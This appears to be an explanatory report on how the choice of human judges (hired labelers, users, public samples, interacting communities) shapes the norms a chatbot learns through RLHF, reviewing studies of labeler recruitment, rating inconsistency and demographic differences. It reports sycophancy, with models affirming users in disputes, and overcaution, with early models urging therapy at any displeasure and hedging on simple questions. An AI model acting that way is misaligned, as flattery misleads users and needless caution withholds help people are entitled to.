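# Whether norms learned from many interacting people differ from norms learned from a labeler pool

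## How a chatbot learns norms from people, and what would count as a difference

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model, which developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next words. With only this training, it tends to reproduce what the text contains, including abuse and prejudice. Developers therefore train it further on human judgments about which responses are better, and those judgments shape what the model treats as acceptable to say and do. The judges may be hired raters, users of the product, a sample of the public, or members of a group who argue with and correct one another. Whether the choice of judges changes what the model learns is partly an empirical question and partly a matter of what counts as a change.

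Suppose a user skipped a sister's birthday dinner without telling her. The sister has stopped answering messages, and the user asks the chatbot, "Was I wrong?" The user may give a reassuring reply a high rating, while a hired rater with a page of instructions may prefer a balanced one. Strangers who read the story may simply answer yes. The sister knows things the user left out, but she can't rate the reply because she never sees it.

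Such judges do disagree in practice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and the community votes on whether they were in the wrong. The community had voted against the writer of every post, but the models affirmed the writer's conduct in 51% of cases. The human rate is 0% only because the researchers picked posts with that verdict, so the gap measures disagreement with one forum rather than with people at large. In the article's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also warn that their human answers probably reflect prevailing American norms, and they do not present those answers as a model of ideal behavior.

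User ratings point the other way. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. For some, the chatbot was sycophantic, telling them what they wanted to hear even when that was inaccurate or against their interests. Compared with the rest, these participants were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to make amends, but they rated the responses as better and trusted the model more. A chatbot trained on their ratings would probably answer the question about the sister differently from one trained on the forum's votes.

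Deployed products show the same weakness. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all requests for personal guidance. Anthropic attributes this partly to Claude having only one party's account.

### Norms, preferences and values

A norm is a rule of behavior that people in a group follow, expect others to follow, and may enforce. This definition condenses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account in *The Grammar of Society*. For example, someone who always warns the host before missing a dinner believes that most people in their circle do the same (an empirical expectation) and that the others expect them to do it (a normative expectation). Given both beliefs, the person prefers to comply. Bicchieri calls this preference conditional because it may disappear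 without those beliefs. Enforcement, if any, is informal and ranges from gossip to ostracism.

Behavior alone does not reveal a norm. People brush their teeth whether or not they expect others to, so tooth-brushing is a shared habit. But hardly anyone would claim a salary in proportion to their education in a workplace where they expected pay to follow seniority. Personal opinions do not reveal a norm either. Bicchieri recounts interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s, who all said they would rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would. Their beliefs about one another pointed to a norm that still had some force, which their own opinions did not show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) calls such opinions personal normative beliefs and such beliefs about others normative expectations, and notes that often only the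 expectations affect what people do. A rating task that asks people which response they like better collects their personal opinions.

A preference is one person's ranking of one response above another. A value is something a person holds to be important, such as honesty or loyalty to family, and it can be the reason for a ranking. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from values, reasons and the norms around them, so an inquiry into what people want should not stop at their preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that a ranking can equally reflect impulse, social pressure or addiction, and does not show why the person holds it. If one rater picks the gentler reply because its tone is pleasant, and another picks it because they believe family members owe one another patience, the dataset records the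 same choice for both. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard training method, cannot tell the two cases apart.

That criticism needs a qualification, because developers often ask raters whether a response is harmless or truthful. Tan and colleagues observe that raters then judge the response against a standard, regardless of what they personally enjoy. They illustrate how much the two can differ with a model that writes copyrighted short stories. Most users might say they would enjoy such a model, but many of them might object to it after considering the legal and moral issues.

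### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such clicks to change how a chatbot behaves. In the basic recipe from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers first train the language model to follow instructions, using example questions with good answers. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. They use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any response a single score. Finally, the chatbot generates many responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers use a reward model for this step because raters could not read everything the chatbot produces during training.

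The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry formula. If response A has the score rA and response B the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this probability as exp(rA) divided by exp(rA) + exp(rB), which reduces to the same formula when top and bottom are divided by exp(rA). Developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose 100 people compare reply A, which suggests an apology to the sister, with reply B, which reassures the user, and 60 choose A. The developers then maximize 60 ln P + 40 ln(1 − P), which peaks at P = 0.6. Putting 0.6 into the formula and rearranging gives exp(rA − rB) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the score gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41. A 90/10 split would give a gap of ln 9, about 2.20, and an even split would give zero. A real reward model fits thousands of prompts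 at once and only approximates these figures.

Only the gap between the two scores matters, since adding ten to both leaves every probability the same. Different patterns of opinion can produce the same gap. It is 0.41 whether all 100 people waver and each would pick A six times in ten, or 60 people are firmly for the apology and 40 firmly against. The last step of training pushes the chatbot toward higher scores, so a 60/40 split among people may not produce a 60/40 mix in what it writes.

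RLHF is now one part of a longer training sequence. Lambert describes growing use of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Advice about a family quarrel can't be checked against a correct answer, so developers still depend on people's judgments or on rules people have written for that kind of question.

Constitutional AI trains a model using written principles. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, prompted a model already trained to be helpful to criticize its own response using one of 16 principles about harmlessness, then revise it, repeating the process if needed. Training on the revised responses is the supervised stage. In the reinforcement-learning stage that follows, a model judges responses in place of the human raters used in RLHF. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that the main difference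 is that anyone can read and dispute a list of principles, while the values in a large set of comparisons stay implicit. Anthropic used a version of the method to reduce sycophancy in 2026. Claude wrote two responses to each of many invented relationship scenarios, and a separate instance of Claude graded them against the company's constitution. The new model's sycophancy rate on relationship guidance was half that of its predecessor, though Anthropic notes that it cannot attribute the drop to this training alone. People still influence the process in two ways. They choose the principles, and, as Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the model applies those principles using a sense of words like "harmful" that it learned from human text in its initial training.

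Neither method determines whose norms the model learns. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, treat both as techniques for putting norms into a model, whether those norms come from a panel of experts or from the affected public. Gabriel (2020) made the related point in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that a developer who lets a model learn from human conduct still has to decide whose conduct to use and whether to leave anyone out.

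### Four sources, and what changes between them

A model's norms come from the people whose judgments developers train it on and from how developers collect those judgments. A labeler pool is a group of people hired to rate responses under written instructions. OpenAI used one for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for RLHF. User feedback comes from people using a finished product, who click thumbs up or down, or just rephrase, complain or leave. A public sample is a group chosen to resemble a population. Developers may ask its members for rules instead of ratings, as in the Collective Constitutional AI experiment. The remaining source is people who interact with one another, either by discussing a case before judging it or by belonging to a community that praises and rebukes its own members.

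| Source | Who judges | What they respond to | Influence on one another | Usual way of combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler pool | Hired raters | Pairs of responses, under instructions | Little, apart from shared guidance | One reward model fitted to all the labels |
| User feedback | Whoever uses the product and reacts | Their own conversation | None through the product | Pooled signals, with more weight for frequent users |
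| Public sample | People chosen to resemble a population | Often proposed rules | Depends on the design | Votes or levels of support |
| Interacting people | Members of a group | Each other's conduct and reasons | Constant | The group's own votes, replies and sanctions, or a count after discussion |

It is easy to confuse having many users with having users who interact. A million users may each talk alone to a chatbot without answering, persuading or rebuking one another. Their ratings reflect norms they learned elsewhere, from families and workplaces, and a company may recover some of those norms from the data. But the users do not form a group with expectations about its members, and on Bicchieri's account a norm consists of such expectations.

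Interaction does not necessarily give better judgments. By Condorcet's jury theorem, which Steingrüber and Baum discuss, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, provided that each voter is right more often than wrong and judges independently. If 101 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If 100 of them copy the other one, the figure falls to 60%. By this reasoning, the solitary users have an advantage over the forum. But the theorem applies only when a correct answer exists apart from the vote, and the rule about birthday dinners probably has no correct answer apart from what people in that circle expect of each other.

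Switching from one source to another usually changes all four columns of the table at once. Suppose a company's users favor the reassuring reply and its labelers favor the candid one. The users may be different kinds of people from the labelers, and they may be answering a different question. Someone who gives a thumbs-up after their own quarrel means something like "this helped me", while a labeler is judging whether the reply fits the instructions. The labelers may also have absorbed a shared view from their guidance, and the company may count a few very active users many times. To attribute a difference to interaction, a researcher would have to recruit the same kind of people, ask them the same question, combine their answers by the same rule, and let only half of them talk to one another before answering.

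The difference may also appear in the labels, the written rules, or the trained model's behavior without appearing in all three. If one pool prefers the apology by 60 to 40 and another by 80 to 20, the labels differ, with score gaps of 0.41 and 1.39. Both reward models still rank the apology higher, and both chatbots may end up suggesting it. A 20-point shift in the opposite direction, from 60/40 to 40/60, reverses the ranking and could reverse the advice. Similarly, two groups can draft quite different principles that lead to the same reply, and two chatbots with the same principle about kindness can apply it differently if they learned the word from different text.

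### When a difference is an error and when it is a finding

If labelers accept the reassuring reply and members of a community reject it, someone may have made a mistake, or the two groups may hold different norms. Coyne argues that which explanation applies depends on the role developers give their labelers, and distinguishes three roles, which are extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. It therefore makes sense to choose annotators who agree with the designers, test them against the designers' answers, and overrule them at will. Disagreement is treated as noise, so whichever group disagrees with the designers about the sister's case is wrong, and the designers learn only that they should recruit or instruct annotators differently.

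Annotators who serve as evidence tell the designers something they could not work out alone. On factual questions, such as a medication dose, expertise matters and agreement among annotators is a good sign. To learn what a community finds offensive, Coyne recommends using representative annotators and recording the share who object, because the spread of opinion is what the designers are trying to estimate. A designer who records a 60/40 split as "not offensive" loses that information. Labelers hired to report a community's view are wrong if the community disagrees with their report. If each group reports its own community's view accurately, a difference between their reports reflects a difference between the communities.

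Authority depends on who the annotators are. A random or representative group can have some standing to decide how a system should behave, roughly as a small legislature does, if the designers have agreed to accept its decisions. Two such groups can differ without either being wrong, and the remaining question is which one had the standing to decide. Coyne argues that designers could be bound by the annotators' answers even though they hire the annotators and write the questions, just as governments set up independent agencies and then keep their distance. A developer has not kept that distance if it screens annotators for agreement with its own staff and then presents the outcome as the voice of the public. Coyne counts this mismatch between how the annotators were chosen and whom they are said to represent among the failures to look for.

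Coyne advises splitting the rating task and giving each part the role that suits it: extension for style, evidence about the community for offensiveness, and authority for politically contested questions. The user's question about the sister would need such a split, because a rater who clicks on the better of two responses answers three questions at once. How warm the reply sounds is largely up to the company. Whether it is rude to miss a birthday dinner without a word depends on what the people around the user expect. Reasonable people disagree about whether a chatbot should pass verdicts on families at all after hearing from one member, and someone has to decide.

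## Recruiting and instructing a labeler pool

A company that hires labelers picks them, writes their instructions and answers their questions. Its own norms can enter at each step, including before anyone rates a reply. Two papers from 2022 illustrate this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early Anthropic assistant. Both systems are long obsolete, but the papers explain far more about labelers than most later documents do.

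### Whose norms enter at each step

OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. It kept the team small so that researchers could communicate closely with them. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. Anthropic recruited Americans, first on Amazon's crowdwork marketplace Mechanical Turk and later on Upwork as well. It tried workers from other countries but judged their data worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic comparison. At first, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data, and the company settled on a regular group of about 30.

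The two companies screened candidates very differently. OpenAI's researchers first labeled a set of texts themselves, then measured how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which replies were better. They also graded the candidates' own answers to delicate prompts on a scale from 1 to 7. The cutoffs were 75% agreement and a grade of 6, though the researchers applied them loosely. Candidates whose sense of what was offensive differed much from the researchers' were unlikely to be selected. Finally, the researchers asked candidates which cultural groups they could recognize sensitive speech for, because OpenAI wanted a broad team and could not legally hire by demographic group. Coyne sees a minor conflict, since the same test selected for both agreement with the researchers and knowledge they might lack.

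Anthropic read its workers' conversations with the model and kept those who wrote in a sophisticated and varied way, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. Because it did not filter on agreement, this left more room for the workers' own norms, although the researchers still chose the workers by their own taste in conversation.

OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. When labeling training data, they had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluations they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same person could therefore rank the same two replies in opposite orders under the two sets of instructions without changing their opinion. For borderline cases in the evaluations, OpenAI told labelers to ask which reply they would rather get from a customer assistant. The labeling form also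 had a box to tick if a reply expressed a moral judgment, next to boxes for violent content and harmful advice. A labeler who used this form to assess replies to the question about the sister's birthday dinner might well mark a plain "yes, you were wrong" as bad customer service.

Instructions to labelers can also affect how the finished model behaves. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it did so partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain matters.

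Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but it did tell them that lying isn't helpful, that the assistant should always be polite, and that it should help as a friend or an expert would. Workers did not always follow this guidance, and often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. The design of the task probably mattered more than the wording of the instructions. To collect data on harm, Anthropic asked workers to provoke the model and then pick the *more* harmful of two replies. The model could learn from this data what to avoid, but hardly ever what a thoughtful answer to a harmful request looks like. Early versions of the model urged users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. The workers probably did not believe in such a rule. The researchers traced the behavior to training too hard on harmlessness, which a model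 can achieve with stock replies.

Labelers then ran into cases that the instructions did not cover. OpenAI's researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room, and Anthropic's discussed hard cases with the regular workers daily on Slack. One answer in such a channel can settle a whole class of cases. If a labeler asks whether to mark down replies that take the sister's side, and a researcher says yes, dozens of people may change their labels that afternoon. This was consistent with OpenAI's purpose, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". It was less consistent with Anthropic's. Coyne argues that the Slack channel diluted the independent judgments the company had hoped for, though it may have been a practical necessity.

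The last step is usually to check agreement. OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time, which the company called poor. These figures measure different things, and both are less impressive than they look, because two people choosing at random between two replies would agree half the time.

An agreement rate also doesn't show why people disagree. Suppose that every comparison has one answer the pool leans toward, and that each labeler independently picks it 84% of the time. Two labelers then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%. Suppose instead that all labelers agree on 45 comparisons in every 100 and guess on the other 55. Two labelers then agree on an average of 45 + 27.5 of them, again about 73%. The same rate can therefore come from a pool with a weak shared view on every comparison or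 from one with no view on more than half of them. OpenAI could seldom have used its training data to tell these cases apart, because most of the comparisons received a label from only one contractor.

Anthropic considered the standard remedy, which is to measure labelers against "golden" answers written by researchers, and found that it worked poorly for open-ended conversation. Workers who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores because it was harder to choose between two replies on those topics. A company that dismissed its lowest scorers would risk losing the people who supplied the most contested cases.

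### The test with held-out labelers

OpenAI wanted to know whether InstructGPT had only learned preferences peculiar to its 40 labelers. It hired more labelers from the same vendors, gave them no screening test and used none of their answers for training. These held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built on, about as often as the training labelers did. They also agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the training labelers, who had been screened.

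In a second check, the researchers split the training labelers into five groups. They trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by the labelers left out. The gap of under three points suggests that the models had learned preferences the whole pool shared.

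The labelers may have agreed because they were doing the same job. The held-out labelers came through the same vendors, used the same interface and worked for the same client under its instructions, so we would expect similar answers if those instructions largely determined how people judged the replies. In the second check, every group had also been screened for agreement with OpenAI's researchers. Neither experiment included people who judged the replies without such instructions.

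The comparison was also easy, because GPT-3 often failed to do what the user asked, and people with quite different ideas of family duty can agree that a reply ignored the question. Only 0.8% of the test prompts asked for a moral judgment, so even if the public had disagreed with the labelers on every one of those, the overall result would have moved by less than a percentage point. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say it leaves open how the model does with broader groups and on questions where people disagree. To test for agreement with the public, OpenAI would have had to recruit members of the public, leave out its own guidance and concentrate on contested prompts.

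### What developers disclose about their labelers

A reader of the InstructGPT paper can trace a behavior of the model to a line in the labelers' instructions, but this is rarely possible for later models. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents of six model families from five companies, up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, for how each company hired, selected and prepared its annotators. Most of the detail came from the earliest papers. OpenAI gave no further detail for GPT-4 and its successors. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic listed the workers' tasks and stated that "data work platforms" manage the workers. Google wrote that it considers gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain" data projects, without making clear whether these include preference labels. Chalkidis found no information on hiring or training for Google's Gemma models or Alibaba's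 Qwen models.

Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, summarize the audit as showing that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. This is nearly right, but Llama 2 is a partial exception. In 2023 Meta described a multi-step test for the model's annotators, which assessed, among other things, how well they fitted its guidelines on sensitive topics. But Chalkidis could not establish that the people who chose between replies took this test, and Meta did not report how many of them there were or what their backgrounds were.

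Academic reporting has improved over the same years, but most papers still do not report training their annotators. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) examined how research papers on language technology describe their annotators. The share that gave the total number of annotators rose from 49.5% in 2018–2021 to 68.4% in 2022–2025, and the share that reported training them rose from 12.9% to 21.0%.

When a company claims that its model learned from "human preferences", an outsider usually can't find out whose preferences those were, what the screening rewarded or what instructions the labelers received. It is often also unclear how much the labelers contributed. Meta wrote that models had generated most of Llama 3's training data.

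### Labels without a settled opinion behind them

Even full disclosure would not establish that labelers held the opinions they recorded. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many may not. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, which people give out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, so describing the same outcome as "90% survival" or "10% mortality" leads to different choices.

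Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent judgments in data of the kind used for RLHF, which required people who had judged nearly the same thing twice. Most preference datasets contain no such repeats, so they used two that do. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning, and counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, compared with 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. The typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on more than half of their pairs, which suggests that the low overall rate came from a few people who supplied many consistent pairs.

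The 36% probably overstates the problem. The PluriHarms rating pairs came from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those, so different scores were appropriate. On the three pairs with equivalent meaning, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. In one extreme case, a person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

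The PRISM researchers also examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt and reply were identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as failures of the task and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could be read as balanced or evasive. These proportions deserve little weight, because the researchers assigned cases to the first two classes largely by whether the content gave people anything to have an opinion about, so greetings produced non-attitudes almost by definition. Random scores for greetings also do little harm to a model's norms.

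In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. For example, if four people call a prompt harmful and six call it harmless, removing three of the six changes the verdict to "harmful" by four to three.

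Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency does not simply average out as noise, because it is associated with more permissive ratings. The data support that, but they do not show that the stricter ratings are right. Part of the association may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 cannot be inconsistent by 15 points, while someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. Filtering for consistency, even when meant as quality control, may therefore replace a lenient norm with a strict one. The researchers did not train a reward model, so they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

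### What training and repeated questions can fix

Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that annotators' demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of them. This makes carelessness a less likely explanation, but it doesn't settle whether a trained professional pool with clear instructions would do better. Clearer guidelines would very likely have helped with the reactor prompts, since a rule that any request to disable safety systems scores 100 would have removed the gap.

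The labels would then record the judgment of whoever wrote the rule. Few people would object to that in the case of reactors. But a rule that the chatbot should suggest an apology whenever someone was left waiting would make the labels about the sister's dinner just as consistent, and nobody could tell from them whether the labelers agreed with the rule. Like screening for agreement, such a rule takes away the independence that Coyne expects of anyone who is to speak for the public.

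Xu and colleagues separate errors, such as a misread instruction or a wrong click, from real differences in judgment, and recommend training and better guidelines only to reduce the errors. In an analysis they cite of two public preference datasets, labelers disagreed on over 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due purely to error. With data like these, a company that trained its labelers until they all agreed would mostly remove real differences of opinion.

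Repeating questions compromises labelers' independence less, because asking someone the same thing twice does not hint at the answer the company wants. Repeats cost money, though Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a small set may be enough. They also don't show when labelers interpret a question differently. A labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass every repeat, and so will a colleague who always takes it to mean "informative". In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) raise the possibility, so far only a hypothesis, that stressful working conditions push a whole pool's choices in the same direction. Averaging would not remove such a shift, and agreement checks would not reveal it, because the labelers would still agree.

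A developer could test the effect of its labeler training by asking labelers the same contested questions before and after they read the instructions. If their answers become more consistent but the average doesn't change, the training has mainly removed noise. If the average moves toward the researchers' own answers, the labelers have probably learned the company's norm.

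## Measuring whether the make-up of the pool changes the labels

The surest way to learn whether other people would have labeled differently is to give the same items to many people of known background and compare their answers. Researchers use this method because two finished datasets usually contain different prompts and replies as well as different labelers, so comparing them rarely answers the question.

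In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) did this for chatbot safety. They had 123 Americans each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Most labeling projects use three to five raters per item. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups defined by age and by race or ethnicity. They dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. For each conversation, raters answered 16 questions about problems such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. If a rater answered "unsafe" to any of them, the researchers counted the conversation as unsafe for that rater.

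*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user writes "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when they return. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. An all-White pool would probably have passed a conversation that an all-Black pool would have flagged. However, the researchers picked this case as an illustration, and with groups this small, a few of the 350 conversations would probably show such a wide gap by chance. The history of lynching makes chance a less likely explanation here, but most conversations have no similar background to help judge whether a gap is due to chance.

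### Separating items, groups and individuals

Homan and colleagues use a statistical model that, in simplified form, treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + conversation + group + individual + remainder

The conversation term is high if nearly everyone finds a conversation unsafe. The group term measures how far the ratings of people of a certain age, gender, race or education differ from the average, and the individual term measures how strict one rater is compared with similar people. The remainder covers everything else, including accidental errors and a rater's own reaction to a particular conversation. Separating those two would require asking the same rater about the same conversation more than once.

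The researchers fitted this model to about 101,000 judgments by 252 raters in the United States and India. The conversation and individual terms alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and adding demographic traits and the phase in which the data was collected raised this to 60%. The groups could still have differed despite this small rise, because an individual's strictness already includes whatever they share with their group. The group terms therefore mostly reassign variation that the individual terms had covered. On their own, the added terms accounted for 28%, but this figure is a poor measure of demographics because collection phase made the largest difference, and the researchers had deliberately put more unsafe conversations into the last phase.

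A simple group term would also miss the disagreement about the lynching tree. If one group rates every conversation half a point less safe than another group does, both groups still rank the conversations the same way. A reward model trained on comparisons would learn the same thing from both, because only the gap between two conversations' scores matters. It would learn something different only if the difference between the groups varied from one conversation to another.

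Homan and colleagues found signs that the make-up of the pool changes the labels. They estimated that Indigenous raters had a 20% chance of calling a benign conversation unsafe and a 53% chance for an extreme one, a rise of 33 points, compared with 11 points for White raters. However, only ten raters were Indigenous. Race and gender also had a combined effect, with South Asian women more likely than White raters to report a problem and East Asian women less likely. The paper also reports a strong effect of age but is inconsistent about its direction, so this result is hard to use.

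Another approach is to check whether raters agree more with members of their own group than with outsiders. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) divide agreement within the group by agreement with outsiders. They measure agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the group shares a distinct view. To test whether a ratio could be due to chance, they shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times and count how often the shuffled groups produce a ratio at least as extreme.

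In the DICES data, Latine raters' agreement was 0.215 with one another and 0.189 with everyone else, a ratio of 1.14. The ratio was below 1 for White raters as a whole but 1.26 for White men, partly because the men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Asian women agreed less with one another (0.073) than with other raters (0.134). Neither age nor gender alone passed the shuffling test. A developer who balanced a pool by gender and race separately could therefore miss differences that appear only when the two are combined.

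Prabhakaran and colleagues also analyzed how offensive 4,309 people in 21 countries found social media comments. North Americans agreed only slightly more with each other (0.143) than with people elsewhere (0.110), though the shuffling test suggests the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Both figures are close to zero, but Prabhakaran and colleagues warn that this measure may understate agreement in large groups, and their other measures gave much higher values.

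### How far labels move

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) presents POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 Americans, recruited to match the US population by sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were, from 1 to 5. Black annotators rated the same comment about 0.29 points more offensive than White annotators did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated it about 0.31 points more offensive than those aged 18 to 25 did. Men and women differed by only 0.02 points.

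In another task, 506 people rated the politeness of work emails on a similar scale. Annotators with a college degree gave scores about 0.15 points lower than those who had finished only high school, and the largest gap between an older age group and the youngest was 0.31. When other participants rewrote the emails to be more polite, the average rating rose from 2.8 to 3.6, more than twice the difference associated with any annotator trait.

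These estimates are less certain than they look because Pei and Jurgens allowed for differences between items but not between individual annotators, most of whom supplied dozens of ratings. Fifty ratings from one unusually strict person therefore counted much like one rating each from 50 people, which makes chance differences between small groups look significant.

They also compared their annotators with the offensiveness scores that the Reddit comments already had. Those scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the average rating by White annotators, but only about 0.4 with the averages for Black and Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens infer that the older scores probably came mostly from White people. But a comment received only about nine ratings, of which perhaps six came from White annotators and one from a Black annotator, and an average of six ratings is less noisy than a single rating.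 If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Agreement among the annotators was 0.29. If we take that as the reliability of a single rating, the average of six ratings has a reliability of 0.71. Correlations shrink with the square root of reliability, so going from six ratings to one would lower a correlation of 0.66 to 0.66 × √(0.29/0.71), or about 0.42, even if Black and White annotators held identical views. The drop that Pei and Jurgens found may be mostly due to having fewer ratings.

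Small shifts in ratings matter to users only if they change which model or reply wins. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* with 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each participant wrote their own prompts, received replies from up to four of 21 models, and scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants got no guidelines on what a good reply was, so their scores are closer to personal opinion than those of InstructGPT's labelers. But because people asked different questions, two groups that rank the models differently may have different tastes or may just have talked about different subjects.

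The rankings changed with the sample. Mistral 7B, a small open model, placed seven ranks higher among participants in Africa than overall, and a small Llama model placed seven ranks lower in Asia. Some of this variation is probably noise, since random samples of 100 people were too small to separate the top ten models reliably.

Kirk and colleagues then ran a simulation closer to the choice a developer faces. They drew panels of 10 to 100 people from the sample, chose the model each panel rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited everyone. Larger panels picked better models. In the US sample, panels of 100 men served the whole population worse than representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 White people served the whole population slightly better than representative ones but served non-White participants worse, which is partly a problem of how to combine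 ratings. A more representative panel would help a developer choose well, but no panel could find one model that most people preferred, because even the most popular model won only 45% of the time when participants saw it beside three random rivals, where chance would give 25%.

Professional role can matter too. Aroyo and colleagues compared their raters' majority verdicts with those of Google's safety experts, who write guidelines for such raters. The two differed on 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. A company that replaced the varied crowd with its experts would therefore change about a third of the labels, mostly toward caution. The experts' training probably explains more of this gap than their age or race does.

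### Groups can differ while individuals stay hard to predict

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) built models to predict how individual annotators would label toxic text. Despite the group differences described above, adding components for each annotator's demographic groups did not significantly improve the predictions. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members.

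Both findings can hold at once. Suppose 100 older and 100 younger people compare two replies to the user who missed a sister's birthday dinner. Sixty of the older people but only 40 of the younger people prefer the reply that suggests an apology. With groups of this size, chance would rarely produce a 20-point gap. Yet someone who guessed each person's choice from their age would be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

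Variance shows the same point if a vote for the apology counts as 1 and a vote against it counts as 0. The combined pool is evenly split, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 away from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. Age therefore accounts for 0.01 / 0.25 = 4% of the variance, and the other 96% is among people of similar age.

That 4% can still determine what a chatbot learns. A reward model fitted to the older people's choices would rank the apology above the reassuring reply, and one fitted to the younger people's choices would do the reverse. Fitting a single score to many people averages out the large differences among individuals but leaves the small difference between the groups.

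Orlikowski and colleagues' test also made it hard for demographics to improve predictions, because their models already learned from each annotator's own labels, which reveal most of what a person's group could. Demographics might help more with an annotator whose labels nobody has seen. Still, the result is evidence against treating one person as representative of a group. If a pool includes only one woman over 60, a developer can learn very little from her labels about women over 60 in general.

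### Questions that divide a pool

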